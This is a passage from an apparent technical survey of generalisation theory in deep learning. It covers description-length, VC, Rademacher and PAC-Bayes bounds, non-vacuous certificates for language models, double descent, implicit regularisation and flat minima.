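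The simplest case is a class in which K bits are enough to describe each function, using a code fixed before anyone sees the data. The class then has at most 2^K members. For a single function chosen in advance, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality says that its population risk exceeds its training error by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the 2^K functions is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, 2^K exp(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives

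gap ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 14.9 for a network with a million 32-bit weights (K = 32 million), although no error rate can exceed 1. A description of 10,000 bits gives about 0.26. A single function fixed in advance (K = 0) gives 0.0055, the margin of an ordinary held-out test with 50,000 examples. For a task with ten equally common classes, once the description exceeds about 2.3 bits per training example, the bound is worse than the 0.9 error rate of random guessing, even if the training error is zero.

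Classes with infinitely many functions need another measure of size. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of inputs that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, because they can split three points in all eight ways if the points do not lie in a row, but cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways. For a class with VC dimension d, the gap is at most on the order of √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors. In networks, d typically grows at least as fast as the number of weights.

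Rademacher complexity uses the actual inputs instead of the worst case. It is the best agreement that any function in the class achieves with coin-toss labels of +1 or −1 on the n inputs, averaged over the tosses. In symbols, this is E[sup (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)], where the σᵢ are the coin-toss labels and the supremum is over all functions h in the class. A value near 0 means the class can barely fit random labels, and a value of 1 means it can fit every possible labelling perfectly. For yes-or-no classifiers, the gap is at most this number plus a sampling term that shrinks as n grows.

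### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tried a version of the coin-tossing exercise on real networks. They gave random labels to all 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. A network with 1.65 million weights still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images but only 9.78 percent on the test images, which is chance level. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100 percent in training and 85.75 percent on the test. A larger network fitted 95.2 percent of random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

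The two CIFAR10 networks have the same architecture, number of weights, training procedure and training error of zero, but one has a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points and the other a gap of 90. Any valid bound that depends only on what they share must be at least 90 points for both, which makes it vacuous. This excludes explanations based on the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity of everything the network can represent. It also excludes uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model, because it ignores the labels.

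Regularisation, the usual remedy for memorising, does not explain why these networks generalise. When Zhang and colleagues removed random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, test accuracy fell only from 89.05 to 85.75 percent. Even with regularisation, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90 percent of the random labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment also counts against one possible defence of the classical theory, that networks can represent complicated functions but in practice use only a small, simple class of them. If networks used only simple functions, training on random labels would have ended with a high training error, because no simple function fits random labels.

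A bound must therefore depend on the particular function that training found, or on the data. The description-length formula meets this requirement. Specifying 50,000 random labels with ten possible values takes about 3.3 bits each, or 166,000 bits in all, so a function that reproduces them almost always needs a description at least that long. The formula then gives a bound of 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. True labels may allow a much shorter description, but someone has to find that description to get a smaller bound.

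### When more data makes the bound worse

After these experiments, many theorists replaced the number of weights in their bounds with the size of the trained weights or their distance from their random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds by training a five-layer network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with training sets of different sizes m. Test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but two prominent bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data divided the error by about 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by at least about 4.8. The weights moved further from their starting values when the network had more examples to fit, and this outweighed the division by √m in the formulas. The bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of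 examples.

One possible cause was that a network's scores have large bumps around its training examples even though its decisions stay simple. Nagarajan found no strong evidence for this. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), he identifies uniform convergence itself as the more fundamental weakness.

Nagarajan and Kolter argue for that conclusion using the case most favourable to uniform convergence. They restrict the class H to the functions that training returns for one data distribution, all of which have a population risk of at most some small ε. They then construct examples in which uniform convergence gives a bound no better than 1 − ε, even over this restricted class.

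In the simplest example, each input is a short signal that reveals the right answer, followed by a very long string of random noise. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, produces a linear classifier whose noise weights are the sum of the noise strings in the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. The noise in a new input is almost unrelated to this sum, so it barely affects the output, and the classifier gets the right answer from the signal.

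If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input, the classifier gets every altered input wrong. Each input's own noise is part of the sum, so reversing it might subtract 32 from the score for the right answer, while the signal adds only 4. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the altered inputs are as plausible a training set as the originals. For almost any training set, then, the function trained on its sign-reversed copy is nearly perfect on the population but wrong on every example in the set. That function is in the class, so uniform convergence has to cover it, even though training on the actual set would never return it. Nagarajan and Kolter prove a similar failure for a wide neural network, and show that PAC-Bayes bounds, explained below, also become nearly vacuous in these examples.

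Most replies to this result accept the proof but apply uniform convergence differently. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that uniform convergence might still work when training includes explicit regularisation. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies linear regression and requires convergence only for functions that fit the training data perfectly. This excludes functions like the mirror-image one, which gets every training example wrong. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) bounds the risk of a surrogate, a related predictor without the troublesome dependence on noise, and then bounds the difference between the surrogate and the original.

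These replies show that uniform convergence can still contribute to a proof when the theorist knows the data distribution. They do not provide a numerical bound for a practical network, but researchers have since used the surrogate idea to obtain one.

### Do the measures at least rank networks correctly?

A bound that is far too large could still help developers choose between networks if it rose and fell with the true gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, 2019) trained more than 10,000 image networks with systematically varied training settings and compared over 40 measures with the observed gaps. Some measures based on the size of the weights ranked networks in roughly the reverse order of their gaps. Measures of how much disturbance the trained weights can tolerate did better.

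But an average over many comparisons can hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports 1.6 million evaluations of 24 such measures across many experimental environments. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one environment. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, which suggests that the growing bounds Nagarajan and Kolter observed depend on the training settings.

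*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) proves that no bound calculated only from the training set and the network can be tight for every learning algorithm and every distribution when models are overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. Suppose a network has fitted its training images perfectly. The labels of unseen images may follow the pattern it has learned, or they may be arbitrary, and the training set and the network could be identical in both cases. The bound would then have the same value in both, so it would be either too low for the arbitrary labels or loose for the labels that follow the pattern. If the bound may also use knowledge of the algorithm, a trade-off remains, because an algorithm that performs well on certain distributions cannot have a bound that is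 tight for all of them.

The proof allows a valid bound to be tight on some distributions. But getting a tight certificate from training data requires a good guess about what the data are like, much as spacing out tests required a limit on how fast a function changes.

### PAC-Bayes and compression

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") turn that guess into part of the calculation. Before seeing the training data, the developer chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over functions that favours the more plausible ones. After training, the developer chooses a second distribution Q, concentrated on functions that fit the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, a function drawn at random from Q has an average population risk of at most

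average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over functions f drawn from Q. It is small if the prior gave high probability to the functions that training found. The guarantee holds for any prior, and a poor choice only makes the bound larger. If Q is a single function with prior probability 2^−K, the divergence is K ln 2, and the bound nearly matches the description-length formula.

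A spread-out Q saves bits because the developer doesn't have to specify each weight precisely. Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well with any value in an interval one eighth as wide. The divergence for that weight is then ln 8, or three bits, instead of the 32 bits needed to store it exactly. With 50,000 examples, a million weights at three bits each still give a bound of about 4.6. For the bound to be lower than the 90% error rate of random guessing among ten classes, a network of this size must average less than about 0.12 bits per weight.

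Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, showed that a generalisation bound can sometimes certify a neural network. They trained networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, then searched for the amount of random noise in each weight that minimised the bound. The certificate covers a noisy version of the network, which draws fresh random weights for each input. For a network with about 470,000 weights, they certified that the noisy version's error was at most 16.1 percent, and its measured error was 3.4 percent. The original network, without noise, had a measured error of 1.8 percent, but the certificate does not cover it. When they trained on random labels, the bound was 1.35, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

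Other researchers shortened the description directly, by training fewer parameters and storing each with less precision. Zhou and colleagues (2019) obtained the first such bound at ImageNet scale, but it certified only that the error was at most 96.5 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for random guessing. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) obtained tighter bounds by restricting training to a small random subspace of the possible weights.

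Language models created another problem because their loss can grow without limit. It is usually −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so it rises indefinitely as p approaches zero. Lotfi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore mixed each prediction with a uniform guess over the V possible tokens, replacing p with (1 − α)p + α/V. This limits the loss, so the usual inequalities apply. For a model of GPT-2's size, they certified a loss of at most about 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. The certificate covers a heavily compressed model that predicts text considerably worse than an ordinary one.

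Later work by the same group and others counted each token, rather than each document, as a data point, which allowed bounds for models with billions of weights. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) studies models whose size and amount of training text are balanced for a given amount of computation. With 20 tokens per weight and 4 bits per weight, describing such a model takes 0.2 bits per token, however large it is. The bound also depends on how much the loss varies and how much it rises when the weights are stored at lower precision. Both terms shrink as models grow, so the certified generalisation gap narrows.

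Because tokens in a text are not independent, the token-level theorems bound only the average loss the model would have if someone kept each preceding passage from the training text and drew the next token afresh. They do not directly cover new documents.

### Which model the certificate covers

Developers may deploy the compressed model itself. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied language models trained on tasks in which a program can check each answer. They trained a large update to Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available model with 4 billion weights. They then trained a student to imitate the result while changing only 3,984 numbers, each stored as one of five values. The student's update took 3,426 to 7,987 bits to describe, depending on the task. The student's certified accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points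 below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the untrained base model.

This is the tightest certificate discussed here for a language model with billions of weights. It covers the student, which kept 84 to 97 percent of its teacher's accuracy, but not the teacher. It also requires the base model to be independent of the training questions. The questions came from public datasets, and this condition fails if any of them were in the base model's training text.

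A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and optimise only the prompt, the instruction given to the model. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used a language model's probabilities as the prior over prompts, so that natural phrasings took few bits to encode. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on recognising hate speech. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" took about 25 bits and had a measured error of 11.2 percent. Its bound certified an error of at most 46.8 percent, at 90 percent confidence. A longer prompt, optimised only for accuracy, took about 120 bits. It had a lower training error but a higher test error, 14.1 percent, and its bound was vacuous. This fits the idea that short descriptions generalise better, but it is one small experiment.

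*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses a surrogate model to certify a network without changing it. The original network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so its population risk is at most the surrogate's risk plus the probability of disagreement. A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the surrogate's risk, and held-out inputs without labels are enough to estimate the disagreement. The sum is loose when the original is much better than the surrogate, because most of the surrogate's errors are then also disagreements and count twice. On CIFAR10, the certified error of the compressed surrogate was 20.2 percent, and disagreement added about 15 points to the bound for the original network.

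In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) bounded the original model's loss in a different way. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their bound adds three main parts: the model's loss when it runs on these features, the difference between this version and the original, and a penalty for the number of ways to choose the pool of active features. For GPT-2 Small, the penalty is about 7 bits, nearly half of the certified total.

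Most of that penalty arises because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate the number of possible pools with a formula that is very loose for a pool this large. The pool contains 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, so choosing it amounts to choosing 177 features to leave out. Counting the choices more closely would cut the penalty to about 1.4 bits and the certificate from 14.8 to about 9.3. The pool also includes 99 percent of the dictionary, which weakens their explanation that the model generalises because it uses a small set of features.

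Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification to the trained models*, claim to certify 30 unmodified ImageNet networks. For one large network with a measured error of 20.3 percent, they report a limit of 30.0 percent. The theorem behind these limits appears to be wrong. It adds to the training error a term that depends on how the training images are spread over 200 regions, but not on the network. In the best version, this term is 26.5 points for most of the networks. A lookup table that stores every training image with its label and answers wrongly on all other images is a counterexample, because the theorem explicitly allows the model to depend on the training data. The table's training error is zero, so the theorem would limit its population risk to 26.5 percent, when the true value is close to 100 percent. When Bazinet and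 colleagues applied the method to CIFAR10, it gave a limit of 90.6 percent, slightly worse than random guessing.

### What a held-out test would have certified

The table compares the certificates for original networks with what a plain test could have shown at the same confidence. For the image networks, the plain test uses the roughly 10,800 MNIST and 9,000 CIFAR10 images that Bazinet and colleagues set aside to measure disagreement, and assumes the error rate on them matches the measured one. For the language models, it applies Hoeffding's inequality to the same 70,000 held-out sequences. The measured losses for the language models come from the versions that run on sparse features, which differed from the originals by 0.2 to 0.5 bits on average.

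| Network and method | Certified | Plain test | Measured | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, compressed surrogate (Bazinet and colleagues) | 3.5% error | 0.7% | 0.5% | 90% |
| CIFAR10 network, compressed surrogate (Bazinet and colleagues) | 35.1% error | 6.5% | 5.8% | 90% |
| CIFAR10 network, PAC-Bayes surrogate (Bazinet and colleagues) | 28.1% error | 6.5% | 5.8% | 90% |
| GPT-2 Small, sparse features (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal) | 14.84 bits | 7.44 bits | 7.37 bits | 15.62 bits |
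| Gemma-2B, sparse features (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal) | 13.60 bits | 6.51 bits | 6.43 bits | 17.97 bits |

The plain test gives a much tighter bound in every row, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge for their own bound. Bazinet and colleagues' best certificates, 1.8 percent for MNIST and 17.4 percent for CIFAR10, also relied on a held-out test, because they came from surrogates trained on a random part of the data and checked on the rest.

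Testing on held-out questions would also have given a tighter guarantee for the compressed students. In mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had 456,285 training questions and estimated the student's training accuracy on a random 4,096 of them. The accuracy they could certify was about 11 points below the measured accuracy. If they had instead kept 4,096 questions, less than 1 percent of the total, out of training and tested the student on those, the margin would have been about 1.9 points. The same test would have worked for the teacher without compressing it.

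A plain test on held-out examples gives a tighter bound than training data does because it needs no penalty for the search over networks. It is the K = 0 case of the description-length formula and rests on the same assumption of independent sampling. Training bounds offer no extra protection if the inputs change, and they make rare failures no easier to rule out, because they too limit an average error. They are most attractive when labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside, but a small n also makes the bounds loose.

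The disagreement method has a practical use when labels are expensive. Bazinet and colleagues compared language models with lower-precision versions of the same models, using only unlabelled text. For some 4-bit versions, they could certify that the error rate had risen by no more than about 2 percentage points. A developer who has already tested the original model could use such a bound to extend the test result to the lower-precision version.

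### What the bounds explain

A test score shows only that a network works on new inputs from the same distribution, whereas a compression bound partly explains why. A function with a short description is unlikely to fit many examples by chance, because there are so few short descriptions. Random labels have no short description, so a network can fit them only by storing them. The same formula therefore accounts for both of Zhang and colleagues' networks, which the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not distinguish.

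The explanation applies most directly to the compressed model. Dziugaite and Roy had to search for suitable noise, and Zhu and colleagues had to train a separate student, because ordinary training produced networks whose descriptions were too long. A good compressed version shows that the task has a simple solution close to the one the original network found, but not that the original's remaining complexity is harmless. In Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, that complexity makes the proof fail. The bounds also do not explain why gradient descent ends up near a compressible function when many other functions fit the training data equally well.

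## What do double descent and implicit regularisation explain?

Compression bounds do not explain why training tends to find simple functions among the many that fit the data equally well. Researchers call a training procedure's preference among such functions implicit regularisation. Interest in it grew after experiments showed test error falling, rising and then falling again as model size increased, a pattern known as double descent. Both matter for extrapolation because developers commonly train small models first and use their errors to judge whether a larger one is worth building.

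### The classical trade-off

Suppose a thousand teams each draw their own training set from the same distribution and fit the same kind of model. At a given input x, the average of their predictions may miss the true value f(x), and the bias is the size of that miss. The individual predictions also scatter around their average, and the variance measures the scatter. For squared error, the expected error on a new observation y at x splits exactly into three parts:

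E[(f̂(x) − y)²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x)) + σ².

Here f̂ is the fitted model and σ² is the noise in y, which no model can predict. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias, because it cannot bend, but low variance, because one unusual data point barely moves it. A polynomial with as many coefficients as data points has little bias but high variance, because it passes through every noisy point and so changes greatly from one sample to the next.

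Statisticians therefore expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve as models grow, and advised choosing a model near the bottom of the U. By this reasoning, a model with no training error is too large. Yet the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels had no training error and still classified most new images correctly.

### Peaks by model size, training time and sample size

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the U-shaped curve to much larger models. In one experiment, they fitted 10,000 handwritten digits with a random features model, a simple network in which training adjusts only the last layer. Test error followed the U up to 10,000 features, where the model could first fit the training data exactly. At this interpolation threshold, the model was useless for classifying digits.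 With more features, the error fell again and eventually dropped below the lowest point of the U.

A network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, behaved similarly. Each digit came with ten target numbers, one per class, so an exact fit had to satisfy 40,000 equations. Test error peaked at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units. Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern in random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees.

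In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the pattern in modern networks. They trained two families of image networks on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, a similar set with 100 classes, and varied the width of the layers. In some runs, they randomly mislabelled up to 20 percent of the training images. They also trained Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to translate from German to English and from English to French.

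On CIFAR10, the test error of ResNet18, an image network, levelled off near the interpolation threshold when the labels were correct and rose to a peak when some labels were wrong. On CIFAR100, the peak appeared even with correct labels. Making the training data harder to fit, for example by adding wrong labels or more examples, moved the peak towards larger models.

Double descent also occurred over training time. With wrong labels in the training set, a large network's test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the last training examples, and fell again if training continued. For medium-sized networks that could only just fit the data, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve, so stopping early was best. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reproduces the training-time pattern on CIFAR10 with 4,000 passes through the data.

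Extra training data also moves the peak, so it can push a model of fixed size into the region of high test error. Some sizes of Transformer translated worse after training on 18,000 sentences than after training on 4,000, and some sizes of image network did not improve with four times as many examples.

Nakkiran and colleagues proposed one rule for all three patterns. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit, on average, with almost no training error. If this number is well below or well above the number of training examples, n, raising it should reduce test error. If it is close to n, raising it may help or hurt. The rule is hard to use for forecasting. The researchers set "almost no error" at 10 percent without a principled reason, and they could not say how close to n is close enough for this uncertainty to apply. A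 developer also has to train the model to find out how many examples it can fit.

Counting parameters does not reliably locate the threshold either. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take about a billion weights, because it has a million images and a thousand classes. However, Zhang and colleagues fitted 95 percent of random ImageNet labels using a network with only tens of millions of weights.

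### Where the peak disappears

Most of these peaks vanish when developers stop training at the best moment. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNet18 on CIFAR100 with correct labels. They found no case in which more data hurt performance when training stopped at the best moment. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can also remove the peak. *Dropout Drops Double Descent* (2023) reports that test error fell steadily as a five-layer image network got wider, even with 20 percent wrong labels. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) confirms that label noise enlarges the peak, but adds that deep learning models do not always show a peak at the threshold.

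According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and image Transformers improve with size. A likely reason is that large language models are usually trained on each passage of text only once or a few times and never fit it exactly, so they stay below the threshold. The smooth curves in those studies are therefore compatible with double descent but do not test it.

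### An exact formula for the peak

Linear regression has the same peak, and there mathematicians can calculate it. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, study data in which y is a weighted sum of p features plus noise with variance σ². In the simplest case, the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Let r² be the sum of the squared true weights, and let γ = p/n be the number of weights divided by the number of examples. If γ is above 1, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the formula assumes the one with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm solution. As n and p grow in a fixed proportion, the excess risk (the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise) approaches

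σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, and
r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

The term with r² is the squared bias and the terms with σ² are the variance. The table gives the values for σ² = 1 and r² = 4, and the number of examples corresponding to each γ for a model with 1,000 weights. The last column comes from a companion formula for the sum of the squared fitted weights.

| γ | Examples for 1,000 weights | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk | Sum of squared fitted weights |
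|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 1.1 | 909 | 0.4 | 10 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 500 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an excess risk of 4, and the fitted model does worse than that between γ = 0.8 and γ = 1.33. Read from bottom to top, the table also shows that more data can hurt. Going from 500 to 909 examples raises the excess risk from 3 to 10.4. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) is about this effect.

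The peak arises because a training set near the threshold contains almost no information about some combinations of features. At γ = 0.9, the least varied combination varies only about 5 percent as much in the training data as in the population. To fit a label error of 1 using a combination whose value is only 0.05, the model needs a weight of 20. On a new input where that combination has a normal value of 1, the prediction is then off by 20.

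Below the interpolation threshold, extra examples fill in poorly covered combinations of features. Above it, the model has so many features that the minimum-norm solution fits the noise by changing many weights slightly. This lowers the variance, which explains the second descent.

In this simple case, however, the risk in the second descent never falls as low as it is at small γ. The n training inputs determine the weights in only n of the p directions, so the model misses a growing share of the true rule as p grows. The weights continue to shrink between γ = 2 and γ = 10, but the excess risk rises from 3 to 3.7, so small weights don't guarantee small error.

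Hastie and colleagues also identify cases where very large models are best. If a few hidden variables determine both the features and the answer, each additional feature is another noisy measurement of those variables. The excess risk can then fall steadily above the threshold and reach its minimum as γ goes to infinity. In another case, a small model lacks some relevant features, so enlarging it reduces bias as well as variance. The lowest error may then lie above the threshold, although with uncorrelated features the error eventually rises again.

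Explicit regularisation also changes the curve. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights, and with uncorrelated features a well-chosen penalty gives lower error than the minimum-norm solution at every γ. In one case with missing features, ridge regression's error was lowest near γ = 1, where the minimum-norm solution's error peaks. The peak therefore depends on the combination of model, dataset and training method, not on model size alone.

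### Two preferences that researchers have proved

The formula assumes the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent finds this solution without an explicit penalty on the norm if all weights start at zero and the steps are small enough. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights are always a weighted sum of those inputs. Only one such sum fits the data exactly, and it is the minimum-norm solution.

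For example, a model with two weights might have a single training example with input (1, 2) and answer 5. The weights (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−1, 3) all fit it. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent can move only along the direction (1, 2), so it stops at (1, 2). If it starts from (4, −2), which gives the same initial prediction of zero, it stops at (5, 0). For a new input (1, 0), the two trained models predict 1 and 5. Their training data and error are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the starting point.

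Classification requires a different argument, because the usual loss never reaches its minimum. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues study logistic regression in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). A linear score w·x determines the class, and the loss for an example with label y = ±1 is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). They assume that some weights classify every training example correctly. Training can then always reduce the loss by making the weights larger, so the weights grow without limit. The predicted class depends only on the direction of w, and Soudry and colleagues prove that this direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, which is the dividing line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, that is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

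This happens because the loss falls exponentially with the score. Suppose the correct class has a score of 10 on one example and 12 on another. The first example then influences the next step about 7 times as much as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. The examples closest to the dividing line increasingly determine where it moves, until the line can't move away from one of them without approaching another.

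Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is extremely slow. The training loss falls as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but for almost all datasets the distance from that direction falls only as 1/log t. At that rate, halving the distance that remains after a thousand steps takes until about step one million. This may explain why further training can improve a classifier long after it has stopped making training errors. The result is specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, tends towards a different solution.

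*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) links the margin to generalisation. Standard bounds guarantee a small generalisation gap for classifiers with a large margin, and gradient descent finds the largest margin available. But that margin may still be small. With enough features, a linear model can separate even randomly labelled examples. The theorem still applies, so gradient descent finds the maximum-margin solution even though the labels contain no pattern to learn. Both theorems identify the solution that training reaches, but whether it predicts well depends on the data.

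### When fitting noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out what the data must look like in *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020). Overfitting is benign if a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as the best possible model. Their conditions concern the minimum-norm solution and the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the inputs along their uncorrelated directions. Two measures count how many directions effectively remain after the k strongest:

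r_k = (Σ λᵢ)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ λᵢ)²/(Σ λᵢ²), with sums over i > k.

If m directions remain and all have the same variance, both measures equal m. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all approach zero as n grows. The inputs must therefore have far fewer strong directions than examples, and far more weak ones. The total variance divided by the variance of the strongest direction must also be small compared with n.

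For 1,000 examples with ten directions of variance 1 and a million of variance 0.00001, r₀/n is 0.02, k*/n is 0.01 and n/R_{k*} is 0.001, all of which are small. The model learns the true rule from the ten strong directions and uses the weak ones to fit the noise in the labels. Each input has a nearly unique pattern in the weak directions, so the weights that fit the noise barely affect predictions on new inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter's failure case for uniform convergence has a similar structure, with a short signal followed by a long string of noise.

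The conditions cannot be met when all features are equally important, as in the table. In that case r₀/n equals γ, so γ would have to approach zero, but fitting noisy labels exactly requires γ to be at least 1. At γ = 10, the noise is almost harmless, with a variance of 0.1, but the model has also lost most of the signal. Benign overfitting requires features of different strengths, so that the model can treat signal and noise differently.

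### What carries over to deep networks

The weights of some very wide networks barely change in training. The network's output is then almost a linear function of the change in the weights, and the minimum-norm theorem applies to that change. Hastie and colleagues stress that this holds only for such "lazy" training, in which the network does not learn new features from the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) likewise notes that a theorem about lazy training may explain why training converges without explaining feature learning.

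Lyu and Li (2020) extended the margin result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. *Position* (2026) reports that they also observed margins growing on MNIST and CIFAR images after the networks had fitted the training data. But the theorem is weaker for these networks than for linear models, because it guarantees only that the weights approach a point satisfying the standard necessary conditions for a maximum margin, which need not have the largest margin.

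Larger networks also appear to fit their training data more smoothly. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measures how sharply a network's output changes as its input changes. In image networks trained on CIFAR10 with 20 percent wrong labels, this sensitivity rose and fell with the test error. Above the threshold, larger networks were therefore less sensitive near the training images. These measurements are averages around known images, and they don't provide a limit on how fast the output can change that would let a tester cover every input between two tests.

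Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues call the bias of training algorithms towards certain solutions crucial, because most solutions that fit the data would generalise badly. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that in large networks the solutions that generalise well vastly outnumber those that don't, so almost any search would find one. He cites Geiping and colleagues (2021), who trained large image networks on the whole training set at every step, instead of on small random batches, and achieved nearly the same accuracy. He also cites Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew random weights until they happened to fit the training data, and found that these networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

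The experiment by Geiping and colleagues is consistent with Soudry's theorem, which concerns gradient descent without random batches, because it shows only that random batches are unnecessary. Random guessing is much stronger evidence because it involves no gradient, but it works only for tiny training sets. If each guess had an even chance of getting each label right, fitting 20 yes-or-no labels would take about a million guesses, and nobody could fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 this way. The claim that good solutions are as dominant at that scale is therefore still an extrapolation.

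### Flat minima

Wilson attributes the abundance of good solutions to flat minima, regions where the weights can change a lot with little increase in training loss. A flat region has a larger volume than a sharp one, so a search is more likely to land in it. Its weights can also be specified less precisely, which makes the network easier to compress and tightens a PAC-Bayes bound.

Wilson measures flatness by effective dimensionality, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where the λᵢ are now the curvatures of the loss in different directions and α is a chosen constant. With α = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum is about 1.9, so the data have effectively determined only two of the four weights. As a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR100 grew wider, its effective dimensionality rose up to the threshold and then fell along with the test error.

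However, flatness depends on how a network stores a function. In a network with the common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, multiplying all weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input, but makes the curvature along some weights 100 times higher. Dinh and colleagues (2017) used such changes to construct sharp minima that generalise exactly as well as flat ones.

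Wilson accepts this and concludes that flatness has a real connection to generalisation but is one factor among several. The comparisons of generalisation measures described earlier support a modest version of this claim, because how well a network tolerated changes to its weights was a useful but inconsistent predictor. Flatness is therefore a reasonable clue when comparing similarly trained networks, but poor evidence about a single network.

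### Do these effects require a new theory?

Wilson argues more broadly that theorists could have explained all of this decades ago. His central idea is a soft inductive bias, meaning that a model can represent any function but is biased towards simple ones among those that fit the data. He illustrates this with a degree-150 polynomial whose coefficients are penalised more heavily for higher powers of x. The polynomial follows a simple curve when the data do but can also fit pure noise, which is the same behaviour that surprised people in the networks of Zhang and colleagues. Wilson also uses a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, to reproduce their results on CIFAR10 with some of the labels wrong.

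He adds that physicists described double descent as early as 1989, and that compression and PAC-Bayes bounds already account for models that can fit noise but usually do not.

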